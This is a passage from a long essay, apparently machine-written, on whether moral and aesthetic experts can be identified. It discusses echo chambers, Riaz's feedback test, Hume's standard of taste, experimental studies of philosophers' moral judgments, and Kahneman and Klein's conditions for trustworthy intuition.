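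1. They rely on other experts to check and reinforce their own abilities and beliefs.
2. They use those same abilities and beliefs to decide who the experts are.
3. Nothing that works independently of their own expertise would reveal that they, or their experts as a group, had failed.

The first two conditions are true of nearly everyone in nearly every field, and a cognitive island adds the third. Someone who chooses a bad mechanic finds out when the car won't start, but a man who takes seduction instructors as his moral guides will get better at lying and manipulating, and his new friends will praise him for it.

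In the illustration, people risk preferring bad advisers if their mistakes are systematic enough to make them wrong more often than right. Someone who knows nothing does no worse than guess, and so has no such preference.

Many accounts of echo chambers blame someone's bad conduct. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the audiences of Rush Limbaugh and Fox News, argued that conservative media leaders had deliberately turned their listeners against other sources. Nguyen doesn't dispute this, but says a runaway echo chamber can form around a person who is honest, careful and open to criticism. Hales argues in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber* (2025) that echo chambers are a predictable result of rational belief formation. In his model, a group combines and magnifies its members' beliefs, and the members become more confident because the group agrees with them. Pescetelli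 and Yeung simulated networks of people who learned whom to trust. People with the same biases formed clusters whose members trusted one another and distrusted outsiders, but only when feedback was missing.

Lackey describes a person raised among white supremacists who may conscientiously conclude that the group's teachers are her best guides, because she judges them by beliefs the group gave her. Lackey takes this as an objection to treating experts as authorities, and argues that people avoid the problem if they weigh an expert's word against their other evidence. This works if they have good evidence from elsewhere, but on a cognitive island the person would weigh the evidence with the same poor judgment she used to choose the teachers.

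### Whether more open-minded listening would help

Nguyen considers several solutions and finds none satisfactory. One is for people to examine opinions they like as hard as opinions they dislike. The philosopher Thomas Kelly recommends this for a different problem, in which people become more extreme because they look for faults only in their opponents' arguments. But equal scrutiny doesn't help the chooser who is right 40% of the time. He has already treated both advisers alike, and he can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

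A more radical idea is to stop selecting advisers at all. Bert Baumgaertner, a philosopher at the University of Idaho, built a computer model of a community that follows a rule he calls Impartiality, under which people let everyone they meet influence them, without first judging who is reliable. Nguyen reports that the rule spread true beliefs only when the model included the assumption that confident people were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

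Nguyen calls the assumption wildly implausible. Jaquiery's experiment gives it some support, since participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But the model depends on more confident people being more accurate than less confident people, and there was no evidence of that. The test was weak because the experiment kept everyone's accuracy within a narrow range. In ethics there is even less reason to expect confidence to go with accuracy, since fanatics are usually confident.

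Even without stubborn believers, listening to everyone would leave some people with worse advice. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the two advisers in the illustration would get correct advice 60% of the time on average. That is much better than following the adviser who is right 30% of the time, but much worse than following the one who is right 90% of the time. On a cognitive island, people can't tell whether they would have chosen the better adviser on their own.

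Baumgaertner's own later work gives another reason for doubt. *The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo chambers* (Baumgaertner and Justwan 2022) models a network in which nobody excludes anyone and people give equal weight to what political friends and opponents tell them. Everyone starts without an opinion on a hard-to-check claim, such as whether a foreign influence campaign decided an election. A few people hear news about it and pass on what they believe. Their contacts accept the first opinion that reaches them, then reject the opposite one because it conflicts with what they now believe. Because people have slightly more contacts who share their politics, a small imbalance in who hears what first can grow into full polarization. Baumgaertner and Justwan conclude that advice to be more open-minded will do less than its supporters hope.

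The last possibility is for people to stop trusting their own judgment more than anyone else's, which Nguyen calls "epistemic egolessness". He thinks this would mean giving up a great deal and may be impossible. He hopes for some compromise, but until someone finds one, he thinks runaway echo chambers are inevitable on any true cognitive island. Real moral disputes may be less isolated. A defender of slavery, for example, could have discovered that his beliefs about race were false without first becoming a better judge of right and wrong.

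## The case that results do test moral advice and taste

Runaway echo chambers form only where no test independent of the experts would reveal their mistakes. Some philosophers think that ethics and taste do have such tests. The philosopher Amber Riaz argued in 2021 that people can test moral advice by watching what happens to those who follow it. More than 250 years earlier, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume looked for a test of critics in the works that people go on admiring for centuries.

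### What happens to people who take the advice

Riaz calls her check Feedback, and her argument runs in four steps:

1. A person starts acting on an adviser's advice, her life gets better, and nothing else of importance changes in that period.
2. Given what everyone knows about people, and a few facts about her situation, this suggests that the advice was correct.
3. The adviser's advice turns out to be correct in a high proportion of cases.
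4. The best explanation of that record is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

Suppose a shopkeeper took the larger share of an inheritance, and he and his brother have not spoken since. A neighbour tells him to hand back the difference and apologise, and he does. A few months later the two families eat together again, and he no longer dreads meeting his brother in the street. His friends know how miserable the quarrel made him and can think of nothing else that has changed, so they have some reason to think the advice was right. One case proves little, but if the neighbour has advised thirty people and most of them have similar stories, luck becomes a poor explanation.

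The friends need some moral judgment to see that the brothers are better off reconciled. Cholbi's argument suggests the objection that anyone who can judge the result doesn't need an adviser. Riaz replies that this judgment is too elementary to make the adviser redundant. A patient can tell that his pain has stopped without knowing which drug would stop it, and the shopkeeper can recognise a good outcome that he couldn't have reached alone. The check also partly provides what McGrath wanted, because people who disagree about abortion will usually agree about the brothers.

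At step 2, the advisees' lives might have improved anyway, because people tend to ask for advice when things are at their worst, and many bad patches end whatever anyone does. To allow for this, the friends would have to compare the neighbour's advisees with people in similar trouble who took different advice or none. At step 4, the neighbour may simply be good at predicting how people will react. Riaz answers that advice is about what to do, so it must rest on some knowledge of what matters as well as on facts. That is true, but the knowledge could be as ordinary as the belief that brothers should get on. If every adviser in town believes that, the successful one stands out for her understanding of people, and her record is no evidence of unusual moral insight.

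### Where feedback picks the wrong adviser

Advice to report a surgeon's dangerous mistakes could be right even if the nurse who follows it loses her job and most of her friends. Riaz accepts that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person doing it, and every such case counts against a good adviser.

An illustration with invented figures shows how much this matters, using the same two advisers as before, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. The last column gives the number of people per adviser a novice would have to watch to have a 95% chance of ranking the good adviser higher.

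| Lives that improve after right advice | Lives that improve after wrong advice | Good adviser's success rate | Bad adviser's success rate | People to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 38% | About 12 |
| 55% | 45% | 54% | 48% | About 400 |
| 45% | 55% | 46% | 52% | No number is enough |

In the first row, a village could tell its good advisers from its bad ones within a few years. In the second, doing right only slightly improves the odds of a better life, so nobody could observe enough cases to tell them apart. In the third, wrongdoing improves those odds, so the bad adviser looks better however long people watch.

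The third row is realistic when the people harmed are out of sight. A man selling his house may follow advice to paint over the damp. He gets a good price and clears his debts. The buyers, who come from another town, find the damp in their child's bedroom, but nobody who knows the seller hears about it. Observers could try to count everyone the advice affected, but then they would have to decide how much of the buyers' loss the seller's gain could justify, which is the kind of moral question people consult an adviser about.

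Riaz sets her examples in a traditional, closely knit community, where people know a lot about one another's lives but are also likely to share one idea of a good life. If a woman returns to a domineering husband on a neighbour's advice and stops complaining, they may count the advice as a success. Riaz quotes Peter Railton, whose early work influenced her account, as observing that long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens or denies their customary entitlements. Years without complaint are therefore weak evidence that the advice was right.

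Experience may eventually correct a community's mistake. In the abstract of a 2026 talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group*, Riaz describes how unexpected experiences can force people to revise how they evaluate things, and can give them new moral concepts. The woman might decide that what she had thought of as care was control. But she would be judging the result by a standard that her neighbours don't yet share, and they would have no reason to think less of the adviser.

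Hard cases are the remaining difficulty. Riaz points out that philosophers who say ethics has no independent check mostly have hard cases in mind, and that nobody has argued for limiting the demand for a check to those cases. She is right that most advice is about more ordinary matters. Still, feedback would be of little use to the daughter whose father has dementia. She could see that he was calmer when she stopped telling him his wife had died, but both advisers had expected that. They disagreed about whether his calm was worth the deception.

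A good record on ordinary cases might justify trust on harder ones, as Sreenivasan argued about kindness. But Riaz doubts that anyone could be a sage on every subject, because applying even an excellent moral theory requires knowing the setting well. The experts she describes know the people they advise. A neighbour who has settled thirty family quarrels has earned trust on the next one, but less trust on whether a hospital should ration a drug.

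### The key in the wine barrel

Hume faced a harder task because he thought beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, not a quality of the object. He still thought it absurd to treat all tastes as equal, and compared rating the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton to saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's.

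Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment of wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a barrel that was supposed to be excellent. Both called it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laughed at them both, but when someone emptied the barrel, they found an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom.

The key in the barrel was an outside check, since people who had tasted nothing odd could see it for themselves. The kinsmen's success is also hard to put down to luck, because a man guessing could have named any of dozens of flavours. Until the key turned up, a bystander who looked for agreement between experts would have wrongly dismissed both men, since each had missed what the other noticed. Hume remarks that their taste would have been just as fine if the barrel had stayed full, though they would have found it harder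 to convince anyone.

The key proves that they could detect small traces of iron and leather. It doesn't prove that the wine was good, or that the traces made it worse. Wine writers today often praise a mature red for a note of leather. Supertasters, people with unusually many taste buds, find some foods bitter that most people enjoy, and it is far from obvious that their verdict on the food is better. Blind tastings that test detection have the same limit. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, also finds that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather with a judgment of the wine.

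Hume thought general rules of art fill the gap. Beauty may be a feeling, but certain qualities in objects naturally cause it, and people can learn by experience which ones do. A good critic can show a bad one a rule, illustrate it with works whose effect the bad critic feels, and then show that it also applies where he felt nothing. Hume says the bad critic must then admit the fault is his own. Hume gives few examples of such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* suggests one for the story, that an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. Knowing this rule would not make anyone dislike the wine, but it could expose a critic who applied it to one barrel and not to the next.

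Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about paintings by Caravaggio. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's receding hand is much too large, which the other had not noticed. If the first visitor keeps noticing things that the second missed, and rarely the other way round, the second has good reason to think that the first has the finer eye. But they must already agree that accurate proportion matters in this sort of picture, since the same hand might not be a fault in a cubist painting.

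### True judges and the test of time

A rule covers one feature of a work, and someone still has to judge the whole. Hume gives that task to what he calls true judges, who have five marks:

- **Delicacy** is the ability to notice small qualities, even when many others surround them.
- **Practice** means long experience of the art in question, and more than one look at the work.
- **Comparison** means knowing enough works of different merit to rank a new one.
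- **Freedom from prejudice** requires a critic to set aside friendships and rivalries and take up the viewpoint of the audience for whom the artist made the work.
- **Good sense** lets a critic see how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all five marks. He admits that such people are rare, and asks, "How distinguish them from pretenders?" He answers that whether someone has the marks is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He adds that men of delicate taste are easy to pick out in society by the soundness of their understanding. This is not much help to a novice, who may mistake a confident, well-read pretender for a man of sound understanding.

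Hume has a stronger argument in what later writers call the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago, and people in Paris and London still admired him in Hume's day. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but his friends and rivals eventually die, and foreigners never cared about them, so in the end people judge only the poems. By Goldman's standard for weighing how many people agree, agreement between such distant readers counts for more than agreement within one literary circle. It still counts for less than fully independent agreement, because most later readers had teachers who told them that Homer was great.

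Hume's own examples have held up unevenly. He thought ranking Bunyan with Addison was as absurd as ranking Ogilby with Milton, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more readers than Addison's essays. He says the Roman playwright Terence holds an undisputed empire over people's minds, but a few pages later admits that French and English audiences don't enjoy one of Terence's comedies. Sometimes a reputation fades because nobody reads the work any more. *Reading David Hume’s “Of the Standard of Taste.” ed. by Babette Babich*, a review of a recent collection on the essay, gives the example of the ancient satirist Lucian, whose books the reviewer had not known and then ordered.

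Caravaggio's reputation collapsed in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth. Windsor notes that people often blame the fall on attacks by a rival painter, Giovanni Baglione, and credit the recovery to one critic, Roberto Longhi. The fall fits Hume's theory, because he expected prejudice to hide merit for a time, though perhaps not for more than two centuries. The recovery is more awkward for the theory, because if a critic's praise can restore a painter's name, the test of time partly measures the influence of critics. Windsor replies that what prompts the admiration doesn't matter, so long as it becomes general and lasts. But a defender who treats every reversal as a delay will never have to accept that the test was wrong.

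The test is also slow. Someone choosing between two critics of new novels can't wait two hundred years, and can learn little from their opinions of Homer, because a pretender can praise Homer too. It might be better to look up what older critics wrote about books that were new at the time. A reviewer who repeatedly picked out unknown writers whom later generations admired would have something like a track record. Even that would not be a wholly independent check. Hume himself observes that each convert to a poet wins over others, so an influential critic may have helped the books to last.

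### Whether the argument goes in a circle

Many of Hume's readers have accused him of arguing in a circle. In 1967 the philosopher Peter Kivy set out the charge as three claims:

1. Good works of art are those that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are those who have the five marks.
3. Critics who have the five marks are those who approve good works.

A novice who doesn't know which works are good has no starting point in this circle. The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand pointed out that the circle affects only how people identify true judges. The judges might exist, and their verdicts might settle what is beautiful, even if nobody could tell who they were. Critics would then be in the same position as moral experts in Cholbi's account, which doesn't help anyone trying to find one.

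Kivy replied that only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good. People can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice from how someone handles matters of fact. He thought they could infer delicacy of taste from how sensitively a person responds to emotion in general. If so, a novice could look for most of the marks without knowing anything about art. Windsor accepts the reply for good sense and freedom from prejudice but rejects it for delicacy, the one mark that belongs to taste itself. Someone who is overwhelmed by every piece of good or bad news may still miss what is in a poem. Hume advised such people to cultivate a taste for the arts as a relief from their sorrows, which suggests he didn't think they already had one.

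Windsor's own solution begins with the test of time. Ordinary readers settle over many centuries which works are great, and true judges have no privileged say. Critics can then draw rules from those works and use the rules to identify people with delicate taste. This removes the circle only to the extent that lasting reputations are independent of critics, and the case of Caravaggio gives some reason to doubt that they are.

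Kivy raised a second worry, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent commentators have been more concerned about it than about the circle. Saying that someone has good sense praises him as well as describing him, so anyone who makes good sense a mark of a true judge has already made a value judgment. A sceptic can ask why these five marks are the right ones, and then why that answer is right. Hume replies that everyone will agree that people with these marks are preferable.

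Windsor isn't sure that everyone would. Some dance music may be best appreciated in a state that doesn't help good sense, and the art critic Clement Greenberg judged paintings without studying them for long. Windsor suggests that there may be many separate worlds of taste, each with its own principles and marks of a good critic. This is more believable than a single standard for all humanity. It also means that a critic who has proved himself to lovers of Italian baroque painting has proved nothing to people outside that world, who are in much the same position as the opponents in Nguyen's moral disputes.

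### Why anyone should care what ideal critics like

Even if people could find Hume's judges, they might see no reason to follow them. In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's essay. If a man who already enjoys thrillers hears that a better-trained reader would prefer Virgil, he may feel no more need to change his habits than a coffee drinker who hears that supertasters find coffee too bitter.

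Levinson starts from works that have lasted, which probably offer experiences unusually worth having, since they have moved people of many eras and cultures. True judges are the people who can fully appreciate these works, so their preferences among other works help show where to find similar experiences. Anyone who wants those experiences therefore has a reason to listen to them. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* builds on this idea by treating a standard as a tool people want for predicting which works will please them most.

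Understood this way, criticism is advice that a novice can try out, much as Riaz's villagers try out moral advice. The thriller reader could follow one critic's recommendations for a year and see whether he is glad he did. Hume gives some reason to hope this would work, since he thought many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out.

But a year of reading changes the reader. He may value Virgil partly because of the effort he has put in, and he can't spend the same year on thrillers to compare. He may also have found a critic who happens to share his temperament. Hume allows for such differences even among good judges, since a man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which age is right. A satisfying year therefore shows that the critic suits this reader. Also satisfying readers with quite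 different temperaments would be better evidence of the critic's superior judgment.

### Judging experts by their explanations

According to Riaz, Driver (2013) holds in *Moral expertise* that people can identify moral experts without relying on results, in the way they identify experts on art, by how convincing they find the experts' explanations of their judgments. Driver also argues that someone is an expert relative to a particular group of people and in a particular domain. Nguyen's partial experts are looking for an expert in this relative sense.

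The proposal works better for art than for ethics. When the gallery visitor explains that the disciple's hand is too large, his companion can look at the hand. Explaining a moral judgment can also point out something the listener missed, such as how a costume looks to the people it caricatures. In a hard moral case, though, the listener has often noticed everything already, and Cholbi's objection that pretenders have reasons too applies in full.

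Driver gives a further reason for caution when she compares moral expertise with skill in a language and argues that being an expert in acting well does not make someone an expert in judgment or analysis. Most fluent speakers of English could not explain when to use "the", and a linguist who can explain it may still make mistakes when speaking. A convincing explanation is good evidence of skill in analysis, but a person in trouble needs an adviser with good judgment. Sancho's kinsmen would have done badly on a test of explanation, since they could offer only the words "leather" and "iron", and their listeners were so unconvinced that they laughed.

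## The case that there is no special moral expertise to find

Searching for the best moral adviser makes sense only if some people judge moral questions better than others. Some philosophers deny this, though they seem to be a minority. Bina and colleagues report a 2022 survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost a hundred countries, most of whom believed in moral expertise. Almost half thought that philosophers both analyse moral questions better than other people and know better what is right, though philosophers are not neutral about their own abilities.

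### Nothing to know, or nobody better placed to know it

The most sweeping denial is that there are no moral facts. John Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims assume objective values and that no such values exist. If he was right, a moral expert would have nothing to know about right and wrong. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018) compares looking for experts in any subject with nothing to know to looking for experts in unicorn biology. A relativist accepts moral truths but thinks they depend on a person's own commitments, so an adviser could be right about her own life and wrong about her client's if their commitments differ. The lack of an outside check doesn't settle this dispute, since number theory has truths that novices can't check.

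Other people accept that there are moral facts but deny that anyone is better placed than others to know them. Sreenivasan traces this idea to the Protestant Reformation, whose leaders rejected the claim that priests control the way to salvation. He makes two objections to it. First, if moral truths don't depend on people, it would be an enormous coincidence for even the least able ordinary adult to be capable of knowing them all. Second, even if everyone could learn the same amount, some people will have learned more so far. Children defer to their parents for this reason, and they are unlikely to catch up the day they become adults.

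Sherman finds a more cautious version of this view in McGrath's work. It holds that people should treat everyone as equally well placed to answer disputed moral questions because they can't tell who is better placed. Sherman suspects that if he gave equal weight to the opinions of everyone in the world, he would become unsure whether women should be the equals of men. The view also seems to require counting the opinions of the dead, many of whom accepted slavery. McGrath allows exceptions, as with the abolitionists.

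### Whether an expert must know the right theory

In his later work, Cholbi argues that what counts as moral expertise depends on which moral theory is true. A moral expert must know the correct theory of what makes acts right or wrong and use it to support her advice. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, only utilitarians can be moral experts. Singer, a utilitarian, and Korsgaard, a Kantian, therefore could not both be experts, however well they argued.

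Sceptics had already used a similar premise, that nobody knows which moral theory is true, to argue that moral expertise is impossible. The philosopher Dien Ho replied that physicists are in the same position. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists.

Cholbi answers that physicists with rival theories can still agree on what they observe. The nearest thing to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a particular case, and people usually consult a moral expert because they are unsure of those judgments. He adds that a theory in physics may be good enough if its predictions come true, whereas a moral theory has to explain why an act is right.

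The hardest case for Cholbi is particularism, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that there are no true moral principles and that a fact that counts against one act may count in favour of another. A particularist might judge every case correctly but have no general principle to offer a novice who asked why he should trust her. Cholbi concludes that particularism fits badly with the social role of moral expert, and he doesn't say which to give up. But such a particularist would be a superb adviser even if she couldn't explain how she reached her judgments. Cholbi shows that an expert without a theory would be hard to recognise, which is his credentials problem again, but not that she would lack expertise.

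### McGrath's puzzle for moral realism

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts and that they don't depend on what anyone thinks. McGrath noticed that people don't behave as if this were so. If Luc believes that the city of Tartu is in Estonia only because a friend who knows geography told him, nobody objects. If John believes that eating meat is permissible only because a friend told him, it seems odd, even if he regards her as a moral expert. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out the puzzle as an argument against realism:

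1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to them does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

People who deny objective moral facts can easily explain the suspicion, since they think the friend has no such fact to report, but realists need another explanation.

Davia and Palmira offer an explanation of this oddness that relies on McGrath's own restriction of the puzzle to pure deference, which excludes cases where the adviser knows more ordinary facts or the person asking is biased, tired or drunk. They argue that without these differences the two people are equals, and that it is unreasonable to replace one's own judgment entirely with an equal's. Even the philosophers who think people should give way most in disagreements recommend only meeting an equal halfway or suspending judgment.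 John's deference is therefore odd for a reason that has nothing to do with whether moral facts exist.

The argument's weak point is its definition of equals, which comes from Thomas Kelly. It requires two people to know the evidence and arguments equally well and to be equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Two chess players could be equally bright and see the same board, yet one might win every game. Judging moral questions may also take a skill of its own. Davia and Palmira say explicitly that moral experts may exist. They argue that a critic of realism can't explain the difference between John and his friend by saying that she sees moral facts he misses, because that would concede that such facts exist. This is a fair defence of realism, but it gives little reason to think that all moral advisers are equals.

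McGrath thinks moral deference seems odd because people want to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and someone who merely defers doesn't understand those reasons. Davia and Palmira object that deference seems odd even when it makes no difference to understanding. Suppose John knows that a panel of excellent moral philosophers will explain the whole question to him after he acts. Davia and Palmira think it would still be suspicious for him to act on a friend's word alone.

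Sreenivasan rejects the third premise. He imagines a man with a tiny flat whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview. The man can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel, so he asks Gina, the most generous person he knows. She says that offering a bed at a friend's house is fine, and he takes her word for it. Few people would find this strange. John's case may seem strange partly because the ethics of eating meat is controversial, as Sliwa suggested. The puzzle is therefore weak evidence that there are no moral experts, since the suspicion has several other possible explanations and doesn't arise with much ordinary advice.

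### Whether moral philosophers judge more steadily

In experiments beginning in the early 2000s, researchers found that people's judgments about philosophers' imaginary cases changed with details that should not matter. Many philosophers replied that the participants were mostly students and that trained philosophers would do better.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared the moral judgments of professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In two of their cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone stops it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People tend to judge Push more harshly, but if they read Push first, they judge Switch more harshly too and often rate the two the same. The order affected philosophers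 about as much as everyone else. Among 91 philosophers with a doctorate and some competence in ethics, the share who rated the cases the same was 50% when Switch came first and 75% when Push came first.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) was a larger study, comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. It added a choice between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200, while a gamble had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the options described by how many people would be saved, and others by how many would die. The table combines this story with a similar one about a nuclear accident.

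| Answer | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch the same, Switch first (2012) | 54% | 55% |
| Rated Push and Switch the same, Push first (2012) | 73% | 71% |
| Chose the gamble when the options counted people saved (2015) | 32% | 43% |
| Chose the gamble when the options counted deaths (2015) | 79% | 83% |

In the 2015 study, half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion. Order seemed to affect specialists in ethics more than other philosophers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The share of specialists who rated the two boxcar cases the same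 was 26% or 56%, depending on the order, compared with 42% or 52% of other philosophers.

One finding from 2012 did not replicate in 2015. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. They seemed to be choosing a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

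Other researchers have had mixed results. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported in 2013 that philosophers, like other people, judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else would do it. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a large online study from 2021 that found no sign of this effect in moral philosophers or laypeople. Taken together, though, the five effects they tested swayed both groups. The philosophers seemed to be swayed less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

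The philosophers looked better in one case, in which a man can save five swimmers from a shark by luring it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the wording had no significant effect on philosophers. This is weak evidence that philosophers have an advantage. The effect on laypeople seems real, but the difference between the groups would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

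### What unsteady judgments can show

The 2012 figures imply that the order decided the answer for at least 19% of philosophers, the gap between 54% and 73%. Whichever answer is right, each of them would have been wrong in one of the two orders. For the disease and nuclear stories, the wording decided the choice of at least 47%.

Some critics think the changes may be reasonable. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that people can learn something from one case that gives them good reason to judge the next differently. That is plausible for students, but less so for philosophers who have known these cases for years. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better. If so, the wording should have had the same effect whether people read a story first or second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman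 found instead that answers to the second story shifted towards answers to the first.

Regina Rini, another philosopher, raised a different doubt, that philosophers whose answers changed may never have settled on a view. By contrast, if someone asked Peter Singer whether it is wrong to let a child drown, he would remember what he has been saying for forty years rather than work it out afresh. The 2015 study weakens this objection, since philosophers who said they had a stable opinion were swayed as much as the rest. If they were wrong about their own stability, they would also be poor guides to which of their judgments other people should trust.

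This evidence doesn't rule out that some people have better moral judgment than others. A person's judgments can be steady without being right, and a bathroom scale that wavers by a pound is more useful than one that always reads ten pounds too heavy. The experiments had no way to score answers as right or wrong, so philosophers might have been closer to the truth on average while wavering just as much. The studies also report averages, which could hide a few excellent judges. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the boxcar problem famous, would have changed her answer if the cases had come in a different order, though they have found no level of expertise at which the effect disappears. Philosophers also discuss these cases because they are hard, and people may be steadier on easier questions, such as whether to return an overpayment.

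The results weaken a common reason for trusting philosophers' immediate verdicts. In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) concludes that special skill in judging such cases by intuition is "largely a myth". He thinks philosophers should always give arguments for their verdicts, even when the intuition is strong.

### What philosophers may still do better

Bina and colleagues describe a proposal by Schaefer and Savulescu that lists six abilities of a reliable moral judge: logic, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, willingness to change one's mind, understanding of other people's situations, and avoidance of bias. Their examples of bias include letting the wording of a question affect the answer, as philosophers did in the experiments. Philosophers could still be better than other people at the other five.

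There is some evidence that philosophers are better at reasoning, which can be tested with questions that have right answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. In another study, philosophers did better on simple maths problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. Neither result shows that studying philosophy caused the advantage, since philosophy may attract people who already reason well. In an earlier study, a 40-hour logic course did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known reasoning puzzle.

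Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, bases a modest account of expertise on this kind of skill. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and draws true conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each, without knowing which is correct. He thinks moral philosophers are usually weak experts. The philosopher Kai Nielsen had denied that moral philosophers have any special technique for moral problems that a lawyer, a novelist or a historian lacks. Mintz-Woo agrees that other people can acquire the skill, but thinks philosophers generally know more about moral theories and how to use them.

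Weak expertise is also easier for a novice to recognise. A philosopher might tell the daughter whose father has dementia that, if his peace of mind justifies hiding his wife's death from him, it might also justify hiding his own diagnosis. She can see the connection once the philosopher points it out, and it may change her mind. She would still have to decide how much his peace of mind matters compared with the truth.

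## Whether skill develops without feedback on outcomes

If people acquire good judgment only by learning how their earlier judgments turned out, ethics may have no experts. A fire commander who misjudges a burning floor finds out when it collapses, but a philosopher who decides it is right to push a hiker in front of a boxcar to save others never finds out whether that was correct. Psychologists have studied how judgment develops in many professions, but mostly in those where someone eventually learns the answer.

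### When intuition deserves trust

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each one would do, and remained sure even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

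Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up an answer from memory. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care units could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who took them through particular cases found the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

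Recognition of this sort requires two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between signs that someone could identify and later events, or between those signs and the outcomes of possible actions.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn these relationships, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Share prices fail the first condition, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. According to Kahneman and Klein, long-range political forecasts fail it too. A firefighter in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage may fail only the second condition, because the building may give warning signs that the firefighter has never had the chance to learn.

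An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. Confidence depends largely on how consistent a person's information is, even if all of it comes from one poor source. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective universities.

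Confidence can match accuracy where feedback is quick and plentiful, as in weather forecasting. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In other studies, people who were 90% sure of a prediction were typically right about 70% of the time. An outsider can take a forecaster's confidence seriously because someone has compared it with the weather, but nobody can make a similar comparison for a moral adviser's confidence about euthanasia.

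### Regular but uncertain environments

A regular environment can still contain a lot of luck. Suppose a poker player needs one more heart to win, and 9 of the 46 cards she can't see are hearts. She must pay $10 for a chance at a pot of $100. She will lose about four times in five, but she is right to pay because she gains about $11.50 on average. If she had to pay $50, she would lose about $21 on average. One hand is weak evidence of her skill, since a bad bet sometimes wins. But the odds are the same every night, so over thousands of hands a player can learn which bets make money on average.

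Kahneman and Klein's second example, warfare, may meet their first condition, but the second is more doubtful, because no general fights thousands of battles.

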